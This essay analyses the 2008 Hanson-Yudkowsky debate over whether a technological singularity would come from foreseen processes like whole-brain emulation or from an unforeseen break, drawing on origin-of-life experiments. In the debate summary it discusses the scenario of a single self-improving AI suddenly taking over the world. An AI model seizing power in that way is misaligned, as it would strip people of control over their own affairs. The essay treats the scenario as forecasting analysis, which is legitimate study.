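# Would a technological singularity come from processes already under study, such as whole-brain emulation, or from an unforeseen break?

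## What is the dispute, and where did it begin?

A technological singularity is a sharp break with earlier trends in growth or capability. Most writers on the subject expect it to come from machines that can do people's mental work, but they disagree about what would cause it. Some point to processes that researchers already study, such as whole-brain emulation, which would copy a particular human brain into a computer. Others compare the arrival of self-improving AI to the origin of life, which nobody could have predicted by extending earlier trends.

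The disagreement took shape in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts; "foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Both men thought machine intelligence would matter more than almost anything before it. They disagreed about how suddenly it would come, whether it would come in one place, and what kind of reasoning could settle these questions in advance.

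### Three senses of "singularity"

Hanson used "singularity" to mean a jump in the rate of economic growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he divided the past into growth eras, long periods in which the economy, or an earlier counterpart such as the number of human hunters, doubled at a roughly steady rate. He estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years under farming and now doubles about every 15. A singularity in this sense is the short transition from one era to a much faster one, and the Industrial Revolution was one. Hanson argued that machines able to do most mental tasks as well as people would be enough to cause another, even if they couldn't outthink anyone.

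In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, as the philosopher Chalmers (2010) recounts in *The Singularity*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the resulting rapid growth in capability an intelligence explosion.

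Chalmers distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines of human level design faster processors and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the series, and either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers treats Good's idea as the core sense of "singularity". Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that he usually meant the same thing by the word.

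The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into use, introducing it in a 1983 opinion article and returning to it in a better-known essay ten years later. He is associated with a third sense of the word, a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The comparison is to a black hole, from whose interior no signal reaches an outside observer. People cannot work out what minds far better than their own would do, so they cannot forecast what happens after such minds appear. They may still be able to predict when that will be. According to Chalmers, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

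The events these senses describe can happen separately. Cheap machine workers of ordinary human ability might speed up the economy many times over without the intelligence explosion Good described, and an explosion inside one laboratory might run for a while before it showed up in output statistics. Hanson also did not accept much of a horizon on prediction, and his article discusses wages, rents and the legal position of robots in the new era in some detail. All three ideas involve a sharp break with earlier trends, and the word "singularity" on its own is best kept for that break.

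### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation is the route to machine intelligence that requires the least understanding of how minds work. Technicians would scan a particular brain finely enough to record the position and type of every part of every neuron, including the dendrites that take signals in, the axons that carry them away, and the synapses where cells meet. They would also need a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Combining the scan with these models would produce a computer model of that brain, which would behave as the brain would if both were accurate enough. The running model is called an emulation. Chalmers sets a slightly lower standard, asking only for approximate patterns of behaviour. Hanson guessed in the IEEE Spectrum article that computers and scanners would be fast and cheap enough within a few decades, and that the models of neuron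 parts might take longer. The economic interest lies in copying. He thought the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less.

The rival route, called direct coding or hand-coding in 2008, was for programmers to write an intelligent system based on their own insights into what intelligence is.

### Trends and causes

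Hanson and Yudkowsky also reasoned in different ways, and this difference mattered as much as any of their beliefs about computers. A forecast can rest on a trend model, which extends a measured pattern into the future without an account of what produces it, or on a causal model, which predicts an outcome from the parts and processes that would produce it.

A student can predict when she will finish her Christmas shopping in two ways. If she has finished three days before Christmas every year, she can expect to do so again, without considering how she will shop. Or she can work out a date from who needs a present, which shops sell it and which afternoons are free. Psychologists tested the second method by asking some students to picture how, where and when they would shop. Those students expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a comparison group expected to finish four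 days before. Both groups finished three days before.

Results of this kind led to the terms "inside view" and "outside view", which Hanson took from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Lovallo. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the plan for the case at hand and the obstacles to it, while one who takes the outside view looks up how similar cases turned out. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives "reference class forecasting" as another name for the outside view, the reference class being the set of cases that the forecaster counts as similar. Trend models correspond roughly to the outside view and causal models to the inside view. The match is only rough because someone has to decide which cases are alike before extending a trend. That decision is easy for Christmas shopping, since one Christmas is much like another, but most of the dispute about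 the arrival of machine intelligence is over which cases it resembles.

### June 2008

The magazine article opened with Hanson expecting a discontinuity more dramatic than those brought by farming and industry. This was bolder than he liked, and in a blog post announcing the article he printed the wording of his last draft, in which such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

On 20 June Hanson restated the forecast more pointedly in *Outside View of Singularity*. He complained that nearly everyone who writes about a singularity takes the inside view, imagining in detail how it might happen and forgetting how quickly errors accumulate in such stories. He proposed looking at the historical record instead. He counted perhaps four earlier transitions to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each with little warning. From their statistics he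 inferred that another was perhaps overdue, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. Hanson thus foresaw an abrupt change on the basis of earlier abrupt changes. The later debate often confused the question of whether a change is foreseen with the separate question of whether it is abrupt.

In the same post, Hanson addressed people who feared that a single AI "in some basement" might take over the world within weeks. He argued that the first to adopt a new mode of growth had gained less over everyone else with each transition, so the next transition should bring only moderate inequality. He added that readers would offer excuses for treating the next singularity as an exception.

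Yudkowsky answered the next day with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. A character named Plato argues that because waking comes out of sleep, life must come out of death, and he dismisses every objection as the kind of special pleading heard from managers of late software projects. His opponent, Phaecrinon, distinguishes three kinds of problem. When engineers understand every part precisely, they can calculate the behaviour of something nobody has built before, as they did for the first Moon landing. When people have done similar tasks many times and tend to be optimistic about them, as with shopping or writing a textbook, past results predict outcomes better than detailed plans do. But when a process differs in its internal structure from anything on record, there may be no reference class to consult. Death could be compared to sleep, or to a candle that burns out and does not light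 again. Two people who start from different comparisons cannot settle which is right, while two people who argue about the internal process at least disagree about something testable. Phaecrinon concedes that even then, one should draw a conclusion only when the support for it is extremely lopsided.

Hanson disliked the parable. In *Parsing The Parable*, he denied having claimed that his outside view was the only one or the best, or that it overrode any inside view. He said the two were "typically of roughly comparable value". He granted that uncertainty about which cases to include weakens an outside view, but replied that an inside view is also weakened because the analyst must pick a few factors out of many and guess at their values. This is a fair but limited answer. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to supply an inside analysis clear enough for others to review, above all on whether one party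 would pull far ahead.

The trouble over reference classes continued, and in a 2010 essay Yudkowsky called it "reference class tennis". One commenter had grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with past jumps in growth and forecast another jump.

### November 2008

The longer debate began on 12 November, when Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that owns a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed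 an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson explained this by arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the difference lay largely in how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources and design. He thought human brains had the advantage of fast feedback, which Engelbart's group lacked.

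Six days into the debate, Yudkowsky set out his method in a post titled "The Weak Inside View". He kept the division of problems from the June dialogue and used the title's phrase for the kind of forecasting that remains possible with "new things under the Sun", in which the forecaster pictures the causal process and draws loose, qualitative conclusions. His example was Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer hardware, which human engineers produced while thinking at human speed. He argued that if better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, whatever the old curve looks like. He would not say by how much, or even that the new curve would be an exponential. He also asked what had caused the earlier jumps in Hanson's series of growth eras, whether the same causes still operated, and how surprised Hanson would be if the series stopped.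 Hanson would not have been very surprised, since he put the chance that it would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

On the same day, 18 November, Hanson listed what he took to be common ground in "Setting the Stage", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in full. He wrote that machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest that it would appear in the next few decades. The two feasible approaches were direct hand-coding, which would need a few big insights and many little ones, and the emulation of real human brains. Long-term trends were a guide to the future, but not a strong one, and some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly". In the comment printed beneath the list, Yudkowsky corrected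 only a point of credit, saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion was Good's and not his own.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly about the route. Hanson thought emulation would probably succeed first, in about two to six decades if reasonable projections held, while Yudkowsky favoured direct coding. They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. So by the time the origin of life came up, neither man was treating machine intelligence as unimaginable.

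The following day, in "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky called the first replicator a break in history that no extrapolation of previous trends could have revealed. This replicator was the first molecule or chemical cycle that copied itself with errors, and so began natural selection. Hanson saw nothing important in this account to dispute. One reader, whom others in the thread called Tyrrell, wondered why Yudkowsky was dwelling on it in that case. The forum LessWrong lists the reader's remark in *All of Tyrrell_McAllister2's Comments + Replies*.

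McAllister's question depends on the difference between known and unlisted routes to a singularity. A known route is a process that forecasters have already described and could give a probability. An unlisted route is one that could cause a singularity but that no forecaster has described. McAllister asked whether present models already give "some significant probability" to a singularity through processes that people know something about, such as the development of brain emulation. If they do, he argued, the origin of life was a crucially different situation, and Yudkowsky cannot draw the lessons he wants from it. McAllister called this condition "a big if" and took Hanson to believe that it holds.

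## What is the origin of life supposed to show?

"The First World Takeover", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, is a short history of the universe up to the first replicator. Yudkowsky wanted to check that he and Hanson agreed about the past before they argued about the future. For about nine billion years after the Big Bang, he wrote, the frequency of any kind of object depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Some stars burned longer or brighter than others, but they passed nothing on to later stars.

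Yudkowsky measures how improbable a design is in bits of optimization. Each bit halves the chance that a random draw would be as good. At 40 bits, the chance is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 bits, it is about one in 10³⁰¹, and nobody would expect such an object to arise by chance anywhere in the universe. Living things are full of designs this improbable, so something other than random draws must have produced them.

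### How copying errors become a search

Yudkowsky supposes that the first replicator had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming, and that it then made 10¹⁰ copies of itself. For someone inspecting objects at random, on every planet with tidal pools, the copies raise the probability of coming across the pattern from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, or from about 100 bits of improbability to about 66. The pattern is still very rare, and any mountain on the early Earth would probably have outweighed all the copies together.

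He thought the errors mattered far more than the copies. Some copies differed slightly from the original, and a few of these copied themselves better. The better ones became common, and their own copying errors produced new designs close to them. Finding a 100-bit design by random draws takes about 10³⁰ attempts. If a lineage can instead reach the same design through ten improvements of 10 bits each, keeping each one it finds, each improvement takes about 1,000 attempts and all ten take about 10,000. This shortcut requires a path of intermediate designs that each work better than the last, and not every design has one.

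On this view, the quantity of living material matters only as evolution's record of how well each pattern replicates. Yudkowsky imagined a small device that rated how well each pattern would replicate and then searched among patterns similar to the best ones. It would gain the same information as evolution while using hardly any material. He also imagined someone replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of life would fall, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and the mass would recover after a few doublings.

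One reader replied that the goal of a search matters too. A brain that appeared by chance and searched only for good chess strategies would not have changed much. This is a fair amendment. Natural selection is a search for things that survive and multiply in the physical world, so its discoveries changed that world.

### Four lessons from one event

The story contains four separate lessons, and a person arguing about AI could accept any of them without the rest. The first is that no one could have predicted the change from trends. Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have guessed it himself, and he thought a forecaster would have needed a causal model detailed enough to picture a kind of search that had never happened. The second is that the change began in one place, with a handful of atoms, and the rest of the universe had no influence on it. The third is that it came from a new kind of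 process rather than more of an old one. The fourth is that it was very large. Yudkowsky suspected, and thought Hanson did too, that life would end up shaping even the distant stars. McAllister's question bears most directly on the first lesson, while Hanson mainly disputed the second.

None of the four is about speed. Yudkowsky himself says that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. The origin of life was abrupt in that a new kind of process began, but its effects built up slowly. Anyone who thinks AI could transform the world in weeks needs another reason to expect that speed.

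The evidence for a single starting place is also weaker than it seems. Yudkowsky pointed out that every agent in the modern world descends from the first replicator. Common descent shows that one lineage survived, but others may have started and died out. Yudkowsky considered this possibility but thought it unlikely, because if replicators formed easily, life would already be widespread among the stars. Several readers objected that people may see no aliens for other reasons. For instance, life might be common but intelligence rare. They were right that an empty sky does not show which step is hard. Hanson thought it more likely than not that life had started somewhere else before the Earth formed.

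### Brains as a second break

Four days later, in "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky used the replicator as a precedent. He imagined two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe up to the first humans but have never noticed intelligence, even their own. One, Believer, predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries. The other, Skeptic, answers that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing this. Believer says that something without precedent has happened once already, and that Skeptic, using the same common sense, would have given the first replicator almost no chance either. Skeptic replies that the record since then shows how slow optimization is.

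When Skeptic demands a mechanism, Believer offers "abstraction", meaning that a brain can use a few designs to learn something about others that nobody has tried. Skeptic compares this to clairvoyance. Even Believer is meant to seem much too cautious, since Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

The dialogue is a good answer to the argument that something will not happen because nothing like it has happened before. It is weaker evidence that any particular novelty will cause a break, because Yudkowsky wrote it knowing which observer would turn out to be right. Someone who expected a comparable break from the first eyes or the first wings could have made the same argument from the replicator and been wrong. Brains differ from eyes and wings because abstraction lets them skip most of the trials that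 evolution has to run. So the case for a further break also has to rest on a mechanism.

### An optimizer with nothing held fixed

Yudkowsky had described such a mechanism in June 2008 in "Optimization and the Singularity" (the title in the debate book ends in "the Intelligence Explosion"). He separates an optimizer, such as natural selection, from the things it works on, such as organisms. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but cats do almost nothing to change that cycle. Similarly, scientists add to human knowledge using brains with the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. The products improve faster and faster because each one makes others possible, while the optimizer works at a steady rate.

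The exceptions include cells, DNA and sex, which changed how natural selection works, and writing and science, which changed how people think. Yudkowsky argued that these few changes were powerful enough to divide history into epochs, even though they left most of the optimizer as it was. A self-improving AI could change all of it. The laws of physics would stay fixed, and at first so would the machine code it ran on, but neither contains the AI's method of looking for better designs. He therefore expected a third break, following natural selection and human thought. *what is the singularity summit*, a text on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase "third era of optimization processes" for what would follow.

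In a later comment he explained the effect with a wheelbarrow. The distance it travels grows in proportion to time if a labourer pushes it at constant speed, but exponentially if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered. Yudkowsky expected an AI below some threshold of ability to make no progress in improving itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and an AI above the threshold to improve explosively.

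The wheelbarrow example is inconclusive because the outcome depends on how strongly progress feeds back into speed. If speed grew only with the square root of distance, distance would grow as the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. Yudkowsky acknowledged the objection that each further improvement might take exponentially more work. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and had not seemed to need exponentially more time for each step. This is a single case, in which an outside process improved brains rather than brains improving themselves. Yudkowsky himself called the whole argument an analogy that could support only qualitative predictions at best.

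### Does the history fit?

Hanson replied the same day by drawing predictions from Yudkowsky's argument. If changes to the optimizer matter most, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and least with other inventions. Hanson listed five main events in the early fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them matched Yudkowsky's middle group, and none matched the top one. The later jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry were similar in size, although Yudkowsky's ranking seemed to imply that the first would be much the largest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers.

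In November, Yudkowsky answered in "Observing Optimization" that population size is a poor measure of optimization. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better, it may replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls, because the supply of rabbits is limited. He would prefer to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, or how much genetic complexity a species can maintain. The biology is sound, but this defence leaves him open to Hanson's earlier question of why anyone should expect a future change in the optimizer to cause a speed-up if such changes did not cause the past ones. Yudkowsky admitted that his preferred quantities are hard to measure from fossils, so the history illustrates his argument without really testing it.

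Readers also questioned the sharp line between life and everything before it. One pointed out that lightning finds short paths, cracks follow the weakest line through a material, and rain carves efficient drainage networks, so Yudkowsky had gone too far in writing that the early universe contained no search except blind search. A river even builds on its own earlier course, but it does not produce other rivers that inherit its shape, so its improvements end with it. The objection does not refute the narrower claim that search across generations began with replication.

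In Yudkowsky's own account, the odds of what would form were already changing before anything copied itself, because long-lived stars made planets more likely, and planets made pools containing the ingredients of RNA more likely. He also mentioned theories in which life began with a catalytic hypercycle, which he described as a set of chemicals in which each makes others more likely to form, until the chain closes into a loop. A single self-copying molecule would then have come later, as a compact version of the loop. In that case, the break would have followed a long series of earlier steps, parts of which researchers can now study.

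### Copying in the laboratory

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can both store a sequence and speed up chemical reactions. An RNA molecule that speeds up reactions is called a ribozyme, and many researchers think the first efficient replicators were ribozymes that could copy RNA. The RNA-copying ribozymes known until recently seemed too complicated to have formed by chance. They were about 150 to 300 nucleotides (units of the sequence) long, and none could copy itself.

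Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, looked for a smaller ribozyme. They began with about 10¹³ sequences, each containing a random stretch of only 20 to 40 nucleotides, and kept the ones that could join short pieces of RNA along a template. After 11 rounds of selection they had three unrelated ribozymes. Seven more rounds, starting from mutated versions, and some trimming produced QT45, which is 45 nucleotides long.

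An RNA strand replicates in two steps. It acts as the template for a complementary strand, which then acts as the template for a new copy of the original. QT45 carried out both steps, but in separate reactions in ice at −7 °C, and each yielded only about 0.2 percent after 72 days. It could build the complement from a mixture of all 64 possible three-nucleotide pieces, with 94.1 percent of the nucleotides correct. To build a new copy of itself, it needed a chosen set of pieces and one longer piece of six nucleotides. QT45 therefore cannot yet sustain its own replication.

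Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹⁶ would fold into this kind of ribozyme. That is about 53 bits of improbability, compared with 100 in Yudkowsky's example. The comparison is loose because his invented figure covered all kinds of objects, while they assume a supply of RNA. Their starting pool had only about one chance in a thousand of containing such a sequence, yet they found three different copiers in it. This suggests that RNA copiers as a class are much more common than this kind.

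Gradual improvements in copying accuracy could produce a sudden change. At QT45's accuracy of 94.1 percent per nucleotide, about 6 percent of 45-nucleotide copies would be perfect. In the simplest model, the original then has to replicate about 15 times as fast as its faulty copies to avoid disappearing among them. At 97.4 percent, which another ribozyme has reached, about 31 percent would be perfect, and the original would need to be only about three times as fast. In a fuller model using measured values for the mutants, Gianni and colleagues found that working variants made up less than 0.5 percent of the population at QT45's accuracy and about 12 percent at the higher one. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) covers this accuracy limit, called the "error threshold," alongside the physics of phase transitions, which are sudden changes of state such as freezing.

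The approach to the threshold may have been long. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) argues that RNA was probably being copied before any ribozyme helped. Strands can act as templates without a catalyst, though slowly and with many errors. Higgs thinks this stage was necessary because a copying ribozyme cannot copy itself alone, but needs another copy of itself and a complementary strand nearby. Even before such ribozymes, selection could have favoured strands that resisted ultraviolet light or stuck to mineral surfaces. If Higgs is right, natural selection is older than the first efficient replicator, and the break was less sharp than Yudkowsky suggests. But no experiment has yet clearly sustained catalyst-free copying over many generations.

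A copier may also fail to spread after it appears. Faulty copies that cannot copy anything still use up the copier's time and materials, and in a well-mixed pool they eventually drive it to extinction. Higgs describes a simulation on a grid where strands stay close to their neighbours, and the copiers survive as long as fewer than about 14 percent of copies are defective. Small compartments such as fatty vesicles protect them even better. This gives some support to the idea that life began locally, for a reason Yudkowsky did not mention, but it does not show that life began only once.

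### Replicators from random programs

Computer experiments are much easier to repeat than the early history of the Earth. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes two older approaches. Ray wrote a self-copying program by hand and let it evolve in a virtual machine called Tierra, while Koza found self-copying programs by random search.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes in a very simple language. They repeatedly paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, and nothing in the set-up rewarded any particular behaviour. In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, only 3 runs in 1,000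 showed a takeover. Even a working replicator planted at the start took over in that time in only 22 percent of runs. Once established, a replicator typically filled half the soup in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size.

The 2024 study concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, not through random luck. Two members of the team have since revised this conclusion with other colleagues. The 2024 study could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test for single replicators in *BFF*. The test runs a program against random partners for several generations and checks how much of it survives. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first replicator.

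| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Half the bytes drawn from working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful byte value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was essential for spreading a replicator, though not an especially good way to find one. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could assemble new strings from pieces they had already copied, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

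These results support Yudkowsky's claim that a forecaster would have needed a causal model. A better mix of ingredients reduced the luck required from about 25 bits to about 16.5, much as planets and pools changed the odds in Yudkowsky's account. An observer who understood the language could have estimated how long a replicator would take to appear, though not the exact moment. An observer who only followed trends would have had much less warning. In the main version of the language, the share of bytes that changed at each meeting rose slowly from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50, then jumped as replicators took over. In other versions, it tended to stay level until the jump.

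How readily self-replicating programs arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes. None appeared by chance in billions of executions, although a planted one often spread quickly. They suspect that the length of the simplest replicator largely determines how likely one is to arise. Nobody knows that length for the chemistry of the early Earth, so these experiments cannot show whether life was nearly inevitable or a very rare accident.

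Replicators also keep changing how they replicate. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, ran 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes on a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 regions, each with a different polynomial to evaluate. Programs that answered correctly met other programs more often, but they still had to copy themselves. The earliest replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, replicators that needed only a few bytes displaced them, and the number of solved tasks grew. The same shift happened without tasks, but more slowly.

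This result partly supports the fixed-optimizer argument and partly counts against it. Programs with no intelligence rebuilt their own means of reproduction, which Yudkowsky had treated as a rare event in evolution, and no runaway followed. Yet the change had a large effect, as he would have expected, because it made room for problem-solving. The processor and the rules for mutation and pairing stayed fixed. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the fixed interpreter in the 2024 soup with Nils Barricelli's older simulations, in which "norms" define the rules of interaction. A closer test of Yudkowsky's third break would need programs that can improve the rules by which they improve.

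## If a singularity is already foreseen, does the comparison fail?

McAllister's objection to the origin-of-life comparison comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Suppose present models do not predict an abrupt change on the scale of a singularity, and one happens anyway. Then it will probably come from an obscure local event that makes most details of the present world irrelevant.
2. Hanson's models do predict such a change, through processes such as brain emulation.
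3. So if Hanson is right, the comparison gives no reason to expect an obscure local event.

McAllister accepted premise 1, which came from Yudkowsky's story. The exact arrangement of molecules had mattered in only one pool, so an observer who surveyed everything outside it would have learned almost nothing about what came next. McAllister expected Yudkowsky to conclude that studying the details of today's world is just as futile.

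A rule about unforeseen changes doesn't cover foreseen ones, so McAllister validly inferred that the origin of life is no evidence that a foreseen singularity will start in one place. It would be a fallacy to go further and infer that a foreseen singularity will not start in one place.

Premise 1 is weaker than McAllister allowed, because being unforeseen and being local have little to do with each other. In December 2008 Yudkowsky mentioned that year's financial crisis, which some people had predicted well enough to profit from. It surprised others, even though the trouble had built up in mortgages and banks across several countries. Foreseen events can also be local. A physicist can calculate in advance that a sphere of plutonium will sustain a chain reaction, but the reaction still happens in one place, too quickly for anyone nearby to respond. In Yudkowsky's example, neutron output doubles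 in a tenth of a second, although each generation of neutrons is only 0.06 percent larger than the last.

### Which lessons need surprise?

Only one of the four lessons in Yudkowsky's story, that no trend could have revealed the change, requires the change to be unforeseen. Even that lesson requires only that trend models missed it. Hanson had a trend model, the series of growth eras, but he based his forecast of emulation largely on a causal model of when scanners, computers and models of neurons would be good enough. If emulation arrives as he described, the causal model will have predicted the break. Only the success of the growth series would show that a trend could have revealed it.

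The lesson about a single starting place holds even if the singularity is foreseen. The first replicator would have formed in one pool even if a perfect chemist had predicted it. But present details are more useful when the route is known. If emulation is coming, the price of scanners and the number of firms that can afford them affect where it starts and how fast it spreads, and people can study both now. McAllister's objection is strongest here because it removes the reason for thinking that research on the question is futile, though it leaves open whether the change will be local.

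A new kind of process is still new if somebody described it beforehand. An AI that rewrote its own methods of improvement would be such a process, while an emulation would begin as an existing brain design on different hardware. The comparison's lesson about size doesn't depend on surprise either, since Hanson foresaw the change and still expected it to be very large.

### Replies to McAllister

One reader pointed McAllister to the title of Yudkowsky's post and argued that anyone considering a world takeover should examine earlier takeovers. McAllister replied that the surface analogy was clear enough but seemed to fail in its deeper structure.

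Another reader suggested a better reply, guessing that Yudkowsky would say no process behind past trends had involved intelligence modifying itself, and that self-modification would change everything whether programmers wrote the first machine intelligence or uploaded it from a brain. On this view, forecasters could correctly predict when and how emulation arrives and still be badly wrong about the following year. It is reasonable to worry about extending any growth curve past that point, but the worry depends on what self-modification would do, which the origin of life gives no evidence about.

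Yudkowsky gave his own answer in a comment on Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He agreed that nobody could have predicted the dawn of life from its overall similarity to any earlier event. But a forecaster could have modelled the atoms, which still behaved as they always had. Such a model might have revealed the cycle that made search possible, which was a new arrangement of familiar parts. Yudkowsky added that he compared self-improving AI to the dawn of life only to judge how large an event to expect, not to extrapolate from one to the other.

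If Yudkowsky used the comparison only to judge size, McAllister's objection does not apply, because an event's size does not depend on whether it was foreseen. But judging the size of one event by another still assumes that they are alike in a way that matters for prediction. Yudkowsky thought they were alike because each changed how the search for better designs works. He chose this reference class of one or two events because of a causal theory, so his estimate of size is only as good as that theory.

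Three weeks later, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky used the replicator differently. The first replicator had to be something that could form by accident, and only the second, made by copying, truly belonged to the new era. He suggested that humans are like the first replicator, because evolution made their minds and no other mind designed them. A designed AI then corresponds to the second. This version does not require the AI to be unforeseen, since the humans who come before it can think about what they are making. Yudkowsky did not present it as an answer to McAllister, but it fits the facts of 2008 better than the original version did.

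### Analogies or abstractions?

Premise 2 requires that Hanson's models predict a singularity. Whether they do depends partly on whether he was justified in putting humans, farming, industry and machine intelligence in one series. Yudkowsky regarded the series as a surface analogy. Hanson had objected to that description earlier in 2008, in an exchange titled *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, saying he had used deeper causes to interpret the pattern of past transitions.

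In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson denied that the choice was between analogies and causal models. He said that an abstraction ignores some details of a thing to emphasize others, and that the right one depends on the question. To work out how hard a hammer hits, a person needs its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, it is enough to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Its texture and colour matter when the question is how it would look on a wall, so no feature is deep or superficial in itself. Hanson claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplied suitable abstractions for machine intelligence, and that the earlier transitions were similar in those terms.

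Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, which describes an abstraction as a boundary around certain things that leads people to expect similar behaviour from them. He thought Hanson had assumed most of what he set out to prove by applying the single word "singularity" to AI and to everything from the first brains to factories. Yudkowsky asked where the boundary came from. One person might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Another, who has never seen anyone drink it, might predict the same from the chemistry of its poison, coniine, which blocks the signals from nerves to muscles.

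Yudkowsky thought Hanson's examples relied on causal reasoning of this kind without acknowledging it. Hanson had written that the cost of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a thin pin ten feet long, which has little volume but is awkward to pack. Anyone who pictures packing it will add shape to the list. Similarly, someone has to think about causes before grouping farming with AI, so even an outside view starts from an inside one.

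Hanson answered that his categories were not an arbitrary list of events. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in growth caused by a wider channel of feedback, and said thousands of researchers had spent decades testing abstractions on such systems. A reader commenting on *Whence Your Abstractions?* rightly noted that "optimization process" is as broad a category as "singularity". Yudkowsky's term covers natural selection, human thought and future AI. Another reader complained that the Socrates example compared a child's reasoning with a graduate's, and said the real issue was how much people think they know about the underlying mechanics. That seems the best point in the exchange, because chemists understand coniine far better than anyone in 2008 understood self-improving AI. A causal model of such AI therefore deserved much less trust than the chemistry.

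Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to this in December. Hanson proposed that people test abstractions on nearby cases, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone following that rule could have anticipated human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers would not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule can therefore fail at just the kind of event in dispute, but his concession does not show which untested abstraction those observers should have trusted instead.

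Yudkowsky's next post, "Underconstrained Abstractions", argued that past data usually fit several abstractions equally well. Moore's Law could describe computing power as a function of time, of growing investment, or of the efforts of researchers who think at a certain speed. Past data cannot distinguish these descriptions because researchers have always thought at human speed, but the descriptions give different forecasts for a world where the researchers run on the chips they design. Hanson still wanted abstractions to be tested, and in a later post, "Vet Abstractions", he called the use of untested ones his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

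Yudkowsky could be right in this argument without McAllister being wrong. Even if the growth series is no guide to the future, the forecast of emulation would still stand, because it depends on scanners, computers and neuroscience, not on whether farming resembles AI. McAllister gave emulation as the example of a known process and did not mention the growth series.

### Did they disagree about foresight?

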